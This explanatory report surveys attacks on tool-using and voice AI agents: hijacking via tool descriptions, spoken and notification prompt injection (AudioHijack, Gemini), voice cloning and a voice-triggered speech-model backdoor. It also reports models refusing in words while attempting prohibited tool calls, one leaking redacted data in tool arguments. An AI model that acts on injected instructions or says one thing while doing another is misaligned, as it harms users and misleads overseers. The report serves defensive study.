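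Training can help models decide when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions and went ahead without asking on the rest. It correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

Questions also take users' time, and not all of them are useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. When *Ambig-DS* allowed agents to ask freely, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions in one set of tasks were about style preferences.

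Because most household requests are clear, an assistant that questions even a small share of them can ask more needless questions than useful ones. Suppose a household makes 20 requests a day and one is ambiguous. An assistant that asks a clarifying question for 85% of ambiguous requests and 10% of clear ones will average 2.75 questions a day, more than two thirds of them unnecessary.

As with the threshold for accepting a request, the best rule for when to ask depends on the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that the model's interpretation is right, and an answer would settle the matter, a question is worthwhile when

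(1 − p) × cost of the wrong action > cost of asking.

If a model is 95% sure who should receive $200 and nobody can recover a mistaken payment, guessing loses $10 on average, so a short question is worth asking. If it is equally sure which song the user wants, it should play the song without asking. This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and the results from *Ambig-DS* suggest that models often fail to recognize when they are uncertain. For privileged actions, developers can avoid relying on the model's judgement by requiring the user to state certain details explicitly.

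### Tool descriptions written to attract the model

A dishonest developer can also exploit the way models choose tools. Skill squatting relied on confusable names, but a language model also reads each tool's description, which the developer writes. *ToolTweak* (2025) identifies names, descriptions and argument formats as the information that most often guides the choice.

Shi and colleagues developed an attack called ToolHijacker to measure this weakness. The attacker publishes a tool on an open platform and wants agents to choose it for a particular task, such as checking the weather. The attacker can't see the other tools, the retrieval system, the language model or the exact wording of users' requests. Even so, on one dataset the retrieval system shortlisted the malicious tool every time, and GPT-4o chose it for 96.43% of the targeted requests.

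These figures measure only how often the agent selects a malicious tool that is already in its library. The harm would depend on what the tool could do and what information the agent gave it. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the rate could be quite different for current agents, although they still choose tools by reading descriptions.

None of the five defences tested was sufficient. StruQ and SecAlign train models to resist instructions hidden in data, but one version of the attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, and SecAlign failed too. Known-answer detection, which tests whether suspicious text disrupts a model's response to a question with a known answer, didn't identify the malicious tool descriptions. Two other detectors looked for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The one that examined text in short sections wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest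 descriptions, but it missed 85.71% of the malicious ones from one version of the attack. It probably missed so many because a fluent advertisement for a tool looks much like an honest description.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, cited in *ToolTweak*, found that a malicious tool description could also change how an agent used other tools and make it reveal private messages. Developers can sometimes change a description after a user has approved the tool, so a check at installation isn't enough. An agent could store the approved description and ask for approval again if the description changes, but this wouldn't help if the original was malicious.

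### Refusing in words but making the call

A model's reply and its tool calls are separate outputs and can contradict each other. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. The models received typed requests for data they were not supposed to access, many written to get around safety training. Rules in ordinary code determined whether a model had attempted a prohibited call.

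The table compares neutral instructions with instructions that told the model to check authorisation and explain any refusal.

| Model | Attempted a prohibited call, neutral → safety instructions | Refused in words but attempted the call, neutral → safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% → 5% | 2% → 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% → 27% | 21% → 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% → 43% | 4% → 5% |
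| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% → 62% | 4% → 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% → 36% | 8% → 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% → 40% | 7% → 4% |

Safety instructions reduced prohibited calls for every model, but in 219 cases, about 5% of the requests made under those instructions, a model refused and still made the prohibited call. A low figure in the last column isn't necessarily good, because a model that never refuses can't produce such a case. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a prohibited call in 79% of the cases where it refused.

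The researchers judged each model's final reply, after its tool calls had ended. In some cases, the model may have retrieved the data, recognised that it was sensitive and then declined to share it. Declining at that stage would limit the damage from a data request, but it would not undo a payment or the unlocking of a door.

A safeguard that checks only the model's reply would miss these cases, and could also miss sensitive data sent in the tool call. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced social security numbers with "[REDACTED]" in its reply while including the real numbers in a tool call's arguments. Safeguards for privileged actions therefore need to check the tool and its arguments before the call runs.

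Cartagena and Teixeira tested a safeguard that blocked prohibited calls and removed personal data from tools' outputs. Under neutral instructions, it reduced the share of cases in which a model made a prohibited call and revealed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted prohibited calls, so any call the rules failed to cover would still have gone through.

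## When audio or text being analysed is taken as a command

Like tool descriptions, web pages, emails and recordings can mislead an agent when someone asks it to read or summarise them. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite an incident on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker only had to post an issue with a specially written title, and a coding agent that read the title then ran the attacker's code.

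### One stream for requests and material

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart, so a music player doesn't carry out the lyrics of a song. A language model receives one long sequence containing its developer's rules, the user's request and the document it has to read. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has learned how to treat them only from examples. The document also has to influence the reply, or the model couldn't summarise it. Prompt injection succeeds when the document influences what the model does as well as what it reports.

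Audio makes a command harder to separate from the material being analysed. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of an audio language model. In audio analysis, a recording is data, such as a meeting to transcribe. In voice chat, the audio can be the user's request, the material to analyse, or both. If someone asks "what are they talking about?" while a podcast plays, the microphone combines the question and the podcast into one signal.

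An emailed document arrives as a separate file, so an application can record where it came from and who produced it, but a live microphone provides no such record. Wang and colleagues point out that hearing speech correctly doesn't establish who said it or whether that person is authorised to give instructions.

An audio language model doesn't need a transcript, so a developer who wants to check one would have to run a separate speech recogniser. That recogniser's transcript may not reflect what influenced the model.

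### Instructions spoken aloud

The simplest spoken injection is a voice in a recording that asks for something. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, gave five models a typed question and a recording in which a synthetic voice asked a different one. In one example, the user asked about the limitations of a kind of software and the voice asked about its strengths. They counted a model as resisting the injection if it kept to the typed question. They repeated the test with standing instructions, called a system prompt, to ignore competing requests.

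| Model | Resisted the injection | Resisted with the protective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 32% |
| SALMONN | 48% | 75% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 98% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 96% |

The protective prompt helped two models a lot, but SALMONN still failed a quarter of the time and Qwen2-Audio failed about two thirds of the time. The injected questions were harmless, so GPT-4o-audio's 3% doesn't mean it would have obeyed nearly every spoken request to send money.

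Hou and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions tended to resist injection less, while models with better safety training tended to resist it more. Five models are too few to establish either pattern, but the first is plausible because a model trained to act on instructions may act on them wherever they appear. Rankings also changed with the type of attack. GPT-4o-audio was the worst at ignoring injected questions but the best at ignoring injected remarks about gender stereotypes.

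A bystander or nearby loudspeaker can also give an instruction while the user is speaking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on user requests overlaid with a second, disguised instruction. Some of the disguised instructions were inaudible, some sounded like noise, and others were audible but hard for the user to understand. The models ran in an isolated test environment, where the researchers recorded their replies and tool calls.

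The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, with rates for individual disguises ranging from 6% to 82%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. Flash-Lite's lower rate may reflect a general difficulty in carrying out spoken instructions, since without any attack it carried out only 42% of users' requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

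These results differ sharply from those of Hou and colleagues. Qwen-omni-turbo resisted 92% of the injected questions in their test but followed 56% of the overlapping instructions in this one. GPT-4o-audio failed less often in this test, 50% of the time compared with 97% in theirs. The tasks and scoring were different, but a developer can't rely on one kind of spoken injection to predict how a model will handle another.

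Liu, Li and colleagues found that warnings in the prompt gave limited protection, so they built a defence that works on the sound itself. It separates the recording into two voices, checks whether they belong to the same person, and blocks the request if the second voice belongs to someone else and says something meaningful. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice. It reduced the average success rate across the ten kinds of attack from 49% to 14%.

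The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park. In a cafeteria it wrongly blocked 14%, and in a meeting room with several people talking, 35%. A family kitchen with the television on probably resembles the cafeteria more than the park. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, and acknowledge that this would be a burden. The defence is also less reliable if the attacker replays or convincingly clones the user's voice.

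### AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues developed AudioHijack, an attack that hides an instruction in a normal-sounding recording. It changes how an audio language model responds, whatever the user has asked about the recording, whereas the hidden commands described earlier made a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong words.

The attacker in this scenario is a third party who can alter the recording but can't see or change the user's request. The recording could be an online video, a music clip or the attacker's own voice in an online meeting. An agent that automatically downloads media from messages or web pages might process the recording without the user choosing to play it. The attacker also needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related model. Many developers publish these parameters.

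The researchers tried to make 13 open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, misbehave in six ways: claiming to hear nothing, refusing ordinary requests, stating false information, giving the user a malicious link, adopting a different persona, and misusing tools. They tested each altered recording with 100 typed or spoken requests that they had not used when preparing it. The tests of the five misbehaviours that didn't involve tools came to 13,000 trials.

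The study used two measures of success. One was how often the model's reply contained the attacker's chosen text exactly. The other, which matters more here, was how often the model actually misbehaved. For most kinds of misbehaviour, three language models judged the replies, and the researchers averaged the results. For tools, they multiplied three proportions:

success = P(model calls the tool) × P(call has valid syntax) × P(call runs with the right name and arguments)

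Each proportion after the first covers only the cases that passed the previous step, so a high score means the model made a working call with the details the attacker wanted.

By this second measure, average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with rates of 15–42% on the tasks without tools. The researchers attribute this to its unusually coarse representation of sound, which gave them less to manipulate. Few developers would adopt such a coarse representation as a defence, since it also discards detail from ordinary speech.

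Three of the models could use tools, and the attack made them search the web, download a file, or look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, and it completed this two-step task in only 59% of trials (0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96), compared with 89–96% for single actions. The two-step task averaged 79% across all three models, the bottom of the overall range, and would have averaged 89% without Voxtral-Mini. The confirmation question reduced the attack's success more than the warning examples the researchers later tried, although nobody had added it as a defence against AudioHijack.

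The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
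| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers made the recordings for Voxtral-Small using Voxtral-Mini, which processes sound the same way but has a much smaller language model. An attacker may therefore not need the parameters of the exact model a company uses. However, the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copies, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower than these figures.

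A model's resistance to ordinary speech is also a poor guide to its resistance to this attack. In Hou and colleagues' test, a version of Phi-4 ignored 94% of the questions a voice plainly asked, but AudioHijack made a version of the same model misuse tools in 78–92% of trials.

Longer recordings weakened the attack. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a clip to make a small model respond that it heard nothing, the success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. They supplied all the recordings as files and didn't test phones, smart speakers or complete assistants. As with the older hidden commands, playing the sound through the air might make the attack much less reliable.

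The study involved no human listeners, so its claim that users wouldn't notice the changes is based on automatic measures of sound quality. The researchers reported the vulnerability to Microsoft and Mistral AI.

### What detected AudioHijack

Nobody had designed a defence for this kind of attack, so Chen, Wang and colleagues adapted several from text and speech recognition and developed one of their own.

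| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning examples | Shows the model examples of normal and injected requests in its prompt | Lowered success by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours |
| Self-check | Asks the model whether its reply fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings |
| Masking | Hides part of the audio and measures how much the model's predictions change | Equal error rate of 21–36% |
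| WaveGuard's alterations | Distorts the recording and measures the same change | Little better than guessing |
| Attention check | Compares how much the model draws on the recording and on the user's request | Caught 93% of attacks |

The warning examples helped more against refusals and malicious links. They barely helped in other cases, even though the researchers had prepared the recordings for a model without this defence and did not try to get around it.

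The self-check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, because such replies look like ordinary failures. It did better with openly malicious behaviour. But if one recording in 1,000 were malicious, the self-check would raise about 140 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Masking relies on altered recordings being fragile, so hiding part of an attack should affect the model differently from hiding part of a normal recording. The method ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean recording 71–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, depending on how much audio the researchers hid. But even at the lowest equal error rate, 21%, it would misjudge about one recording in five, far too many for a check that decides on its own whether to allow a payment.

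The attention check uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each part of the input contributes to the next word. AudioHijack shifts attention from the user's request to the recording in a recognisable pattern. When the researchers modified the attack to evade the check, the check caught 69% of attacks, down from 93%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the reported precision implies that the false alarm rate also rose, from about 2% to 8%. The check needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model from another provider may be unable to run it.

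### Notifications read by Gemini

A voice assistant can also treat text it reads aloud as instructions. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (June 2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes how this happened with Google's Gemini on Android phones. When the phone's owner asked Gemini to read their notifications, it treated text in an attacker's message as instructions. The attacker only needed to make a notification appear through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or a similar service, with no malicious app on the phone.

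The simplest result was a false report, in which SafeBreach researcher Or Yair made Gemini attribute an invented message to one of the owner's real contacts. A driver who heard it from their own assistant would have had little reason to doubt it.

Yair also made Gemini take privileged actions. In demonstrations, it opened connected windows and made the phone join a Zoom call and stream video. It saved a false name to its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the owner's recent messages. This memory is tied to the owner's account, so a message received on a phone could later affect Gemini on other devices. Wang and colleagues warn of this risk in agents generally, because an agent can reuse stored information in a later conversation, when the sound or text that produced it is gone.

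Google had already strengthened Gemini after SafeBreach's earlier work with malicious calendar invitations, in which a hidden instruction triggered an action only after the user said something harmless, such as "thanks". When Yair tried the same approach with notifications, Gemini refused every time. From its behaviour, he inferred that a new check compared the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission.

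The check was weak because Gemini's output could include a question that the user hadn't heard or understood. The user said "yes" to something harmless, and the check accepted it as an answer to the other question. In the Portland case, the Echo took the word "right" in a conversation between two people as confirmation. Here the user was talking to the assistant, but was answering a different question from the one the check applied the "yes" to.

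SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. SafeBreach says Google gave it high priority and confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier, which screens text for injected instructions, had mitigated the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fix was on Google's servers, so users didn't need to install anything, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Users who don't want Gemini to read their notifications can turn the feature off.

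The published account presents demonstrations but no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack worked. SafeBreach argues that the design remains flawed as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text. A classifier can block the injections it recognises, but it makes the same kind of fuzzy judgement as the model it protects, and someone may eventually find wording that gets past it.

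### Training models to separate instructions from data

StruQ and SecAlign, the training methods that failed to stop ToolHijacker, were designed for injected instructions of this kind. StruQ sends the trusted request and the untrusted data in separate fields. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), reserved markers separate the fields, and software in front of the model stops attackers from inserting those markers into the data. StruQ trains the model on examples with and without injected instructions, always using the reply to the trusted request as the correct answer.

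Suppose the trusted request is to write a program that finds prime numbers, and the data field contains the range but also an instruction to write an anagram of "fire". The correct reply contains only the program. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train the model to prefer this reply over one that includes the anagram.

These methods work well against handwritten injections, but attackers can test many versions and keep the ones that succeed. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known handwritten techniques succeeded against StruQ close to 0% of the time, and automatically optimised ones about 60% of the time. According to Chen, Peng and colleagues, the strongest adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

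They trace part of this weakness to how Meta-SecAlign measures progress. Its training increases a margin m:

m = β × [log(π(good | attacked) ÷ π₀(good | r)) − log(π(bad | attacked) ÷ π₀(bad | r))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the same probability for the original, undefended model. "Good" is the reply to the trusted request, "bad" is the reply to the injected one, and "attacked" is the input containing the injection. The constant β sets how strongly the comparison with the original model counts.

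The two methods differ in r, the input given to the original model. Meta-SecAlign uses the attacked text, while SecPO uses the same text with the injection removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives the bad reply 90% of the time with the injection and 0.1% of the time without it. If a model in training still gives the bad reply half the time, that is a large improvement on 90%, so Meta-SecAlign puts less pressure on it to change. But it is still far worse than 0.1%, so SecPO keeps pushing the model to change.

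SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, another language model tried up to 240 injections against the model in training, and the researchers kept the most effective one. They then reused these examples to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Up to 800 adaptive attempts per task, AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
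| Up to 800 adaptive attempts per task, text instructions | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Fixed injections, DTaP | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

AgentDojo and DTaP are sets of tasks for agents that use tools. In the adaptive tests, the attacker succeeds on a task if any attempt works. On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign looked nearly secure against fixed injections but was hardly better than no defence against a persistent attacker. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent can be trusted with a lock or a bank account.

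SecPO is a large improvement, and the test attacks used different search methods from the training attacks. Still, the attacker succeeded on seven of 80 tasks (8.8%), and with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. In the main tests, the attacker also couldn't see the model's parameters, whereas AudioHijack assumes that the attacker can.

This kind of training can make a model less useful. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links it to shortcuts, in which a model reacts to superficial features of the text, refuses harmless requests and does worse on ordinary material. SecPO seems to have avoided most of this, at least on standard tests. The Qwen model trained with it completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, up from 89.7% before training, and its science and mathematics scores barely changed.

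Delayed instructions expose another gap. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 2,002 AgentDojo episodes. Injections meant to take effect immediately never succeeded, but those triggered by a later user message succeeded in 11.8% of episodes, always when that message arrived. By then the malicious text was part of the conversation history, and the new input was an innocent remark from the trusted user. The calendar attack on Gemini used the same kind of delay.

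Audio poses a more basic problem, because these methods assume that the application can tell the model which input is trusted. An application can label an attached recording as untrusted, but a microphone may pick up a user's request and a stranger's voice together. Marking the whole recording as trusted would give the stranger the user's authority, and marking it as untrusted would mean that the model should ignore the user's request. The application would first have to separate the voices, and the software Liu, Li and colleagues built to do this wrongly blocked about one request in three in a busy meeting room.

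## Using the speaker's voice as a permission check

Separating the voices in a recording doesn't identify the speakers. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. It seems convenient for protecting a lock or a bank account because the owner is already speaking, but it can accept the wrong person, and even a correct match doesn't prove that the owner asked for the action.

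### How a system compares voices

During enrolment, a person records some speech and the system stores a template of the features that distinguish their voice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, describe two ways to use the template. Identification picks the enrolled person whose template is most similar to the new speech. Verification compares the speech with one person's template and accepts it if the similarity is high enough:

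identification: choose the person i with the highest sim(x, eᵢ)

verification: accept if sim(x, e) ≥ t

Here x is the new speech, e is a stored template and t is the threshold. Identification is good enough for choosing whose playlist to play. Using it to control a lock would be dangerous without a minimum score, because it would select the most similar family member even if a burglar were speaking.

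Verification is still fuzzy matching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes these errors:

| Threshold | Other people accepted | Owner rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 9% |

The equal error rate is 3%, but a lock should probably use a threshold of 0.8 or higher, because false accepts do more harm there than false rejects. The figures also depend on who the other speakers are. A system that rejects 97% of random strangers may do much worse against the owner's sister, or against someone who has a recording of the owner.

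Some systems verify a speaker by comparing a fixed phrase with the same phrase from enrolment, while others can use any words the speaker says. The wake word is a convenient fixed phrase because every request starts with it. But a system that checks only the wake word doesn't verify who says the rest of the request.

### What Light Commands found

Sugawara and colleagues distinguish between recognising a voice to personalise content and authenticating it to restrict access. The smart speakers in their 2020 study offered only personalisation, and it was off by default. When it was on, Google Home and Alexa speakers treated unknown voices as guests, blocking them from making purchases but letting them unlock doors.

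The researchers thought smart speakers blocked strangers' purchases because the devices couldn't determine which account to bill. Unlocking a door doesn't raise this problem because it works the same way for everyone. If they were right, the purchase block was mainly a by-product of billing, and nobody had designed an equivalent for the door.

Phones and tablets authenticated the speaker by default, but Apple and Google checked the voice only on the wake word. After the researchers enrolled a woman's voice, phones carried out commands even when she said only the wake word and a man said the rest. An attacker therefore needed only a recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri" or "OK Google", which owners said whenever they used the assistant hands-free.

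Even that recording wasn't always necessary. The researchers tried stock voices from an online text-to-speech service that offered 18 in English. On all four phones and tablets they tested, they found one that passed as the enrolled woman without being adjusted to sound like her.

Trying 18 voices makes a lucky match much more likely. If each voice had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass on a given device 17% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, at least one would pass 60% of the time. Success on all four devices suggests that false accepts were fairly common, but the test was small. The researchers enrolled only one woman, and the devices ran only two companies' assistants.

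The Siri and Alexa apps also required an unlocked phone before they would open a front door or disable an alarm, so a matching voice wasn't enough for those commands.

### What voice profiles protect today

Amazon, Google and Apple still present voice profiles mainly as a way to personalise answers, although each also uses them to control access to some things.

According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, a voice profile lets Alexa address people by name, read out their calendars and send their messages. It can also limit shopping to recognised members of the household. The owner has to choose this limit, and according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, it doesn't cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay transactions. The voice ID page doesn't mention locks.

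Google says its version, Voice Match, tells people apart, allows hands-free use and helps the assistant recognise a voice in noisy places. According to Google, the assistant treats anyone whose voice doesn't match as a guest and gives them no personal results. A guest can still ask for music, which the assistant plays from the default service of the first person who set up Voice Match, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

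Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes a clearer use of Voice Match as a permission check. Household managers can let only people with matched voices search their cameras' video history, or let guests and children search it too. Gemini also filters sensitive topics from its answers to guests by default, and always filters them for children whose voices it matches.

With the filter, a false reject can give someone more access instead of less. If a household has turned the guest filter off and Gemini fails to recognise an enrolled child, it will presumably treat the child as a guest and give unfiltered answers.

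Google warned on an older help page that someone whose voice resembles the owner's might be able to send an email or view the calendar. GearBrain's *Google Home smart speaker* quotes a version of the warning that also mentions making a payment.

It is harder to establish what Google's voice profiles do for locks. In the Google community forum thread *Can speakers only allow voice match users to activate Smart locks?*, jwizard95, a new lock owner, worried that a stranger outside the house could ask the speaker to open the door. A Google specialist replied that Voice Match would block an unrecognised voice, but only if the makers of both the speaker and the lock fully supported it. Another specialist on the Google Nest Community forum told a smartwatch owner that Gemini doesn't unlock doors or garages, although the older Google Assistant does. The lock maker Nuki says that voice locking and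 unlocking through Google Home don't currently work, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation involving PINs.

Forum replies are weaker evidence than official documentation, and these two describe different products. Google's developer guide *Secondary User Verification* suggests that much of the responsibility lies with device makers, who decide when the assistant should demand a second form of proof. For example, a lock could require one only when the owner's electronic key fob isn't near the door. An owner therefore has to check how a particular lock behaves and can't assume that enrolling a voice protects it.

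Apple's HomePod uses voice recognition to control some privileged actions. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* describes Personal Requests, which let people send and read messages, make phone calls and run shortcuts on their iPhone. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* tells each member of the household to turn on two-factor authentication first. Two-factor authentication helps protect the account, but it doesn't check who is speaking each time.

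The evidence on how Apple handles locks is also thin. GearBrain's *Apple HomePod* says that Siri can give someone control of secure accessories, including door locks, if it recognises their voice. A user on Apple Discussions (2022) quoted Apple as saying HomePod might send a notification to the owner's iPhone to authenticate some requests, but added that this had never happened to them. Apple may therefore use voice recognition alone for some requests and combine it with a phone for others.

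### Cloned voices

Speaker verification assumes that only the owner can produce the owner's voice. Voice-cloning software undermines that assumption because it can imitate a particular person from a recording, whereas the stock voices in the 2020 tests passed by luck. Raising the threshold doesn't help much against a good clone, because a threshold high enough to reject the clone would also often reject the owner. Once someone has copied the owner's voice, the owner can't replace it the way they could replace a stolen password.

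A second check can look for signs that software produced the speech. ASVspoof, a series of public research competitions, compares detectors of this kind. A clone then has to pass both checks:

P(clone accepted) = P(voice matches) × P(detector misses it | voice matches)

Suppose a cloned voice matches the owner's template 90% of the time and the detector misses 5% of those matches. Each attempt then succeeds 4.5% of the time, down from 90% without the detector, but an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker switches to a generator that is new to the detector, and the detector misses 40% of matches, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time.

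A detector's result on familiar generators can't rule out the second case. Developers train detectors on the synthetic speech available at the time, and new generators may leave different traces. Carlini and colleagues' classifier for distorted commands had the same weakness.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) found in *You Are the Trigger* that clones can still differ measurably from real speech. In one speech model they had trained to distinguish speakers, a person's real recordings and clones of that voice formed separate clusters. But they used only one cloning program, and the cloned speech used sentences from audiobooks while the real recordings came from other sessions. Some of the separation may therefore reflect differences in what was said and how it was recorded. A detector that relied on those differences would fail against a clone that lacked them.

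### A backdoor triggered by the owner's voice

Krčo and colleagues mainly studied an attack that needs no fake voice when it takes place. The attacker plants a backdoor in a speech recognition model, which is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Here the trigger is a particular person's natural voice. The altered model transcribes other people normally, but when the target speaks, it can add a request that the target never made.

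The attacker must alter the speech model before the victim uses it, for example as a malicious employee or a compromised supplier. They also need recordings of the target, and two minutes of real speech was enough in the main tests. After that, they don't need to access the victim's microphone or play any sound.

Krčo and colleagues tested the attack on recordings of the actor Judi Dench. They altered two speech models so that transcripts of her speech would include an added instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium added the instruction to the transcripts of 93.2% of her recordings and 1.7% of other people's, while Qwen2.5-Omni 3B did so for 77.4% and 3.3%. The researchers then gave the altered transcripts to four ordinary AI agents with access to a simulated bank.

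The first two columns of results show how often an agent made the transfer after receiving the added instruction. Multiplying these percentages by the insertion rates gives a rough estimate of the transfer rate across all of Dench's recordings, including those in which the speech model added nothing.

| Agent | Transfer after added instruction, Whisper | Transfer after added instruction, Qwen | Estimate for all recordings, Whisper | Estimate for all recordings, Qwen |
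|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82% | 76% | 77% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 71% | 71% | 66% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 95% | 53% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku | 48% | 49% | 45% | 38% |

The instruction arrived as part of the user's own request, so the agents had little basis for flagging it. By contrast, an agent can at least label an injection hidden in a web page as outside material. The estimates are approximate because the researchers tested at most 32 altered transcripts from each of three versions of each speech model. GPT-4o's results with Whisper also varied widely between versions.

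The backdoor can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, which could turn "don't unlock the door" into "unlock the door". In a separate test, an altered Whisper model correctly added or removed a negation in 35% of Dench's suitable recordings and 1.6% of other people's. The alteration also made the model worse at ordinary transcription, raising its word error rate on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%, so a company that tested the model might notice that something was wrong.

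Dench was an unusually easy target. In a simpler test, in which the model replaced the whole transcript with a fixed phrase, 90% of her recordings triggered the backdoor, compared with only 50–68% for four other actors. Background noise reduced her figure to 81%, and moderate echo reduced it to 84%. Limiting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone call reduced it to 53%, though this varied widely between versions of the model.

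Further training on clean data was the most effective defence for Whisper. It reduced the response rate to 2.3% or less for both speakers tested, even when the training data didn't include their voices. It removed less of the backdoor from Qwen, whose average response rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5% after training on one clean dataset.

Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also helped at first, reducing the response rate to below 13%. But when the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, the rate rose to 53–99%.

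Neither speaker verification nor synthetic-speech detection would stop the attack, because the voice really is the owner's. Someone reading the transcript would see a plausible request and no sign of the trigger. A second speech recogniser from a different supplier would probably leave out the extra sentence, so comparing the two transcripts would reveal it, although Krčo and colleagues didn't test this. The transcripts would have to be compared before the agent acted.

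### Identity, address and authority

Wang and colleagues distinguish three things a voice agent needs to establish: where speech came from, whether it was meant for the agent, and whether it has the authority to influence the agent's actions. Authority depends on the action, so the same person may be allowed to turn on a lamp but not open the front door.

A voice check addresses only the first of these, so it can lead to the wrong decision even when it recognises the speaker correctly.

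| Situation | Who is speaking? | To the device? | Allowed to request this action? | Likely result of a voice check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Portland couple discuss their floors | Members of the household | No | Yes | Pass |
| An enrolled child asks to unlock the front door | A member of the household | Yes | No | Pass |
| A trusted house-sitter asks to unlock it | Someone without a voice profile | Yes | Yes | Fail |
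| An attacker plays a clone of the owner | The attacker | Yes | No | Pass, if the clone is good enough |
| A backdoor adds a payment to the owner's request | The owner | Yes | Yes, but they didn't request it | Pass |

The case in the last row needs another check to confirm that the system has the right request, as it would if a recogniser wrote "unlock" for "lock".

A permission can also depend on circumstances that a voice can't convey. A parent may allow a child to unlock the door after school but not at midnight, and a house-sitter's permission may last a week. An assistant that treats a voice match as general permission can't represent these limits.

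### What a voice match is worth

A voice check can still be useful evidence. Its value depends on how much more often it accepts the owner than the person trying to get in:

odds of a genuine owner after a match = odds before × P(match | owner) ÷ P(match | other person)

Suppose that one in 100 requests to open a door comes from someone who isn't allowed to open it, and that the voice check accepts the owner 97% of the time. If the check accepts 3% of strangers, about one in 3,200 accepted requests is unauthorized. But if the unauthorized speakers use clones of the owner's voice that also pass 97% of the time, a match provides no information about whether the speaker is the owner, and the share stays at one in 100.

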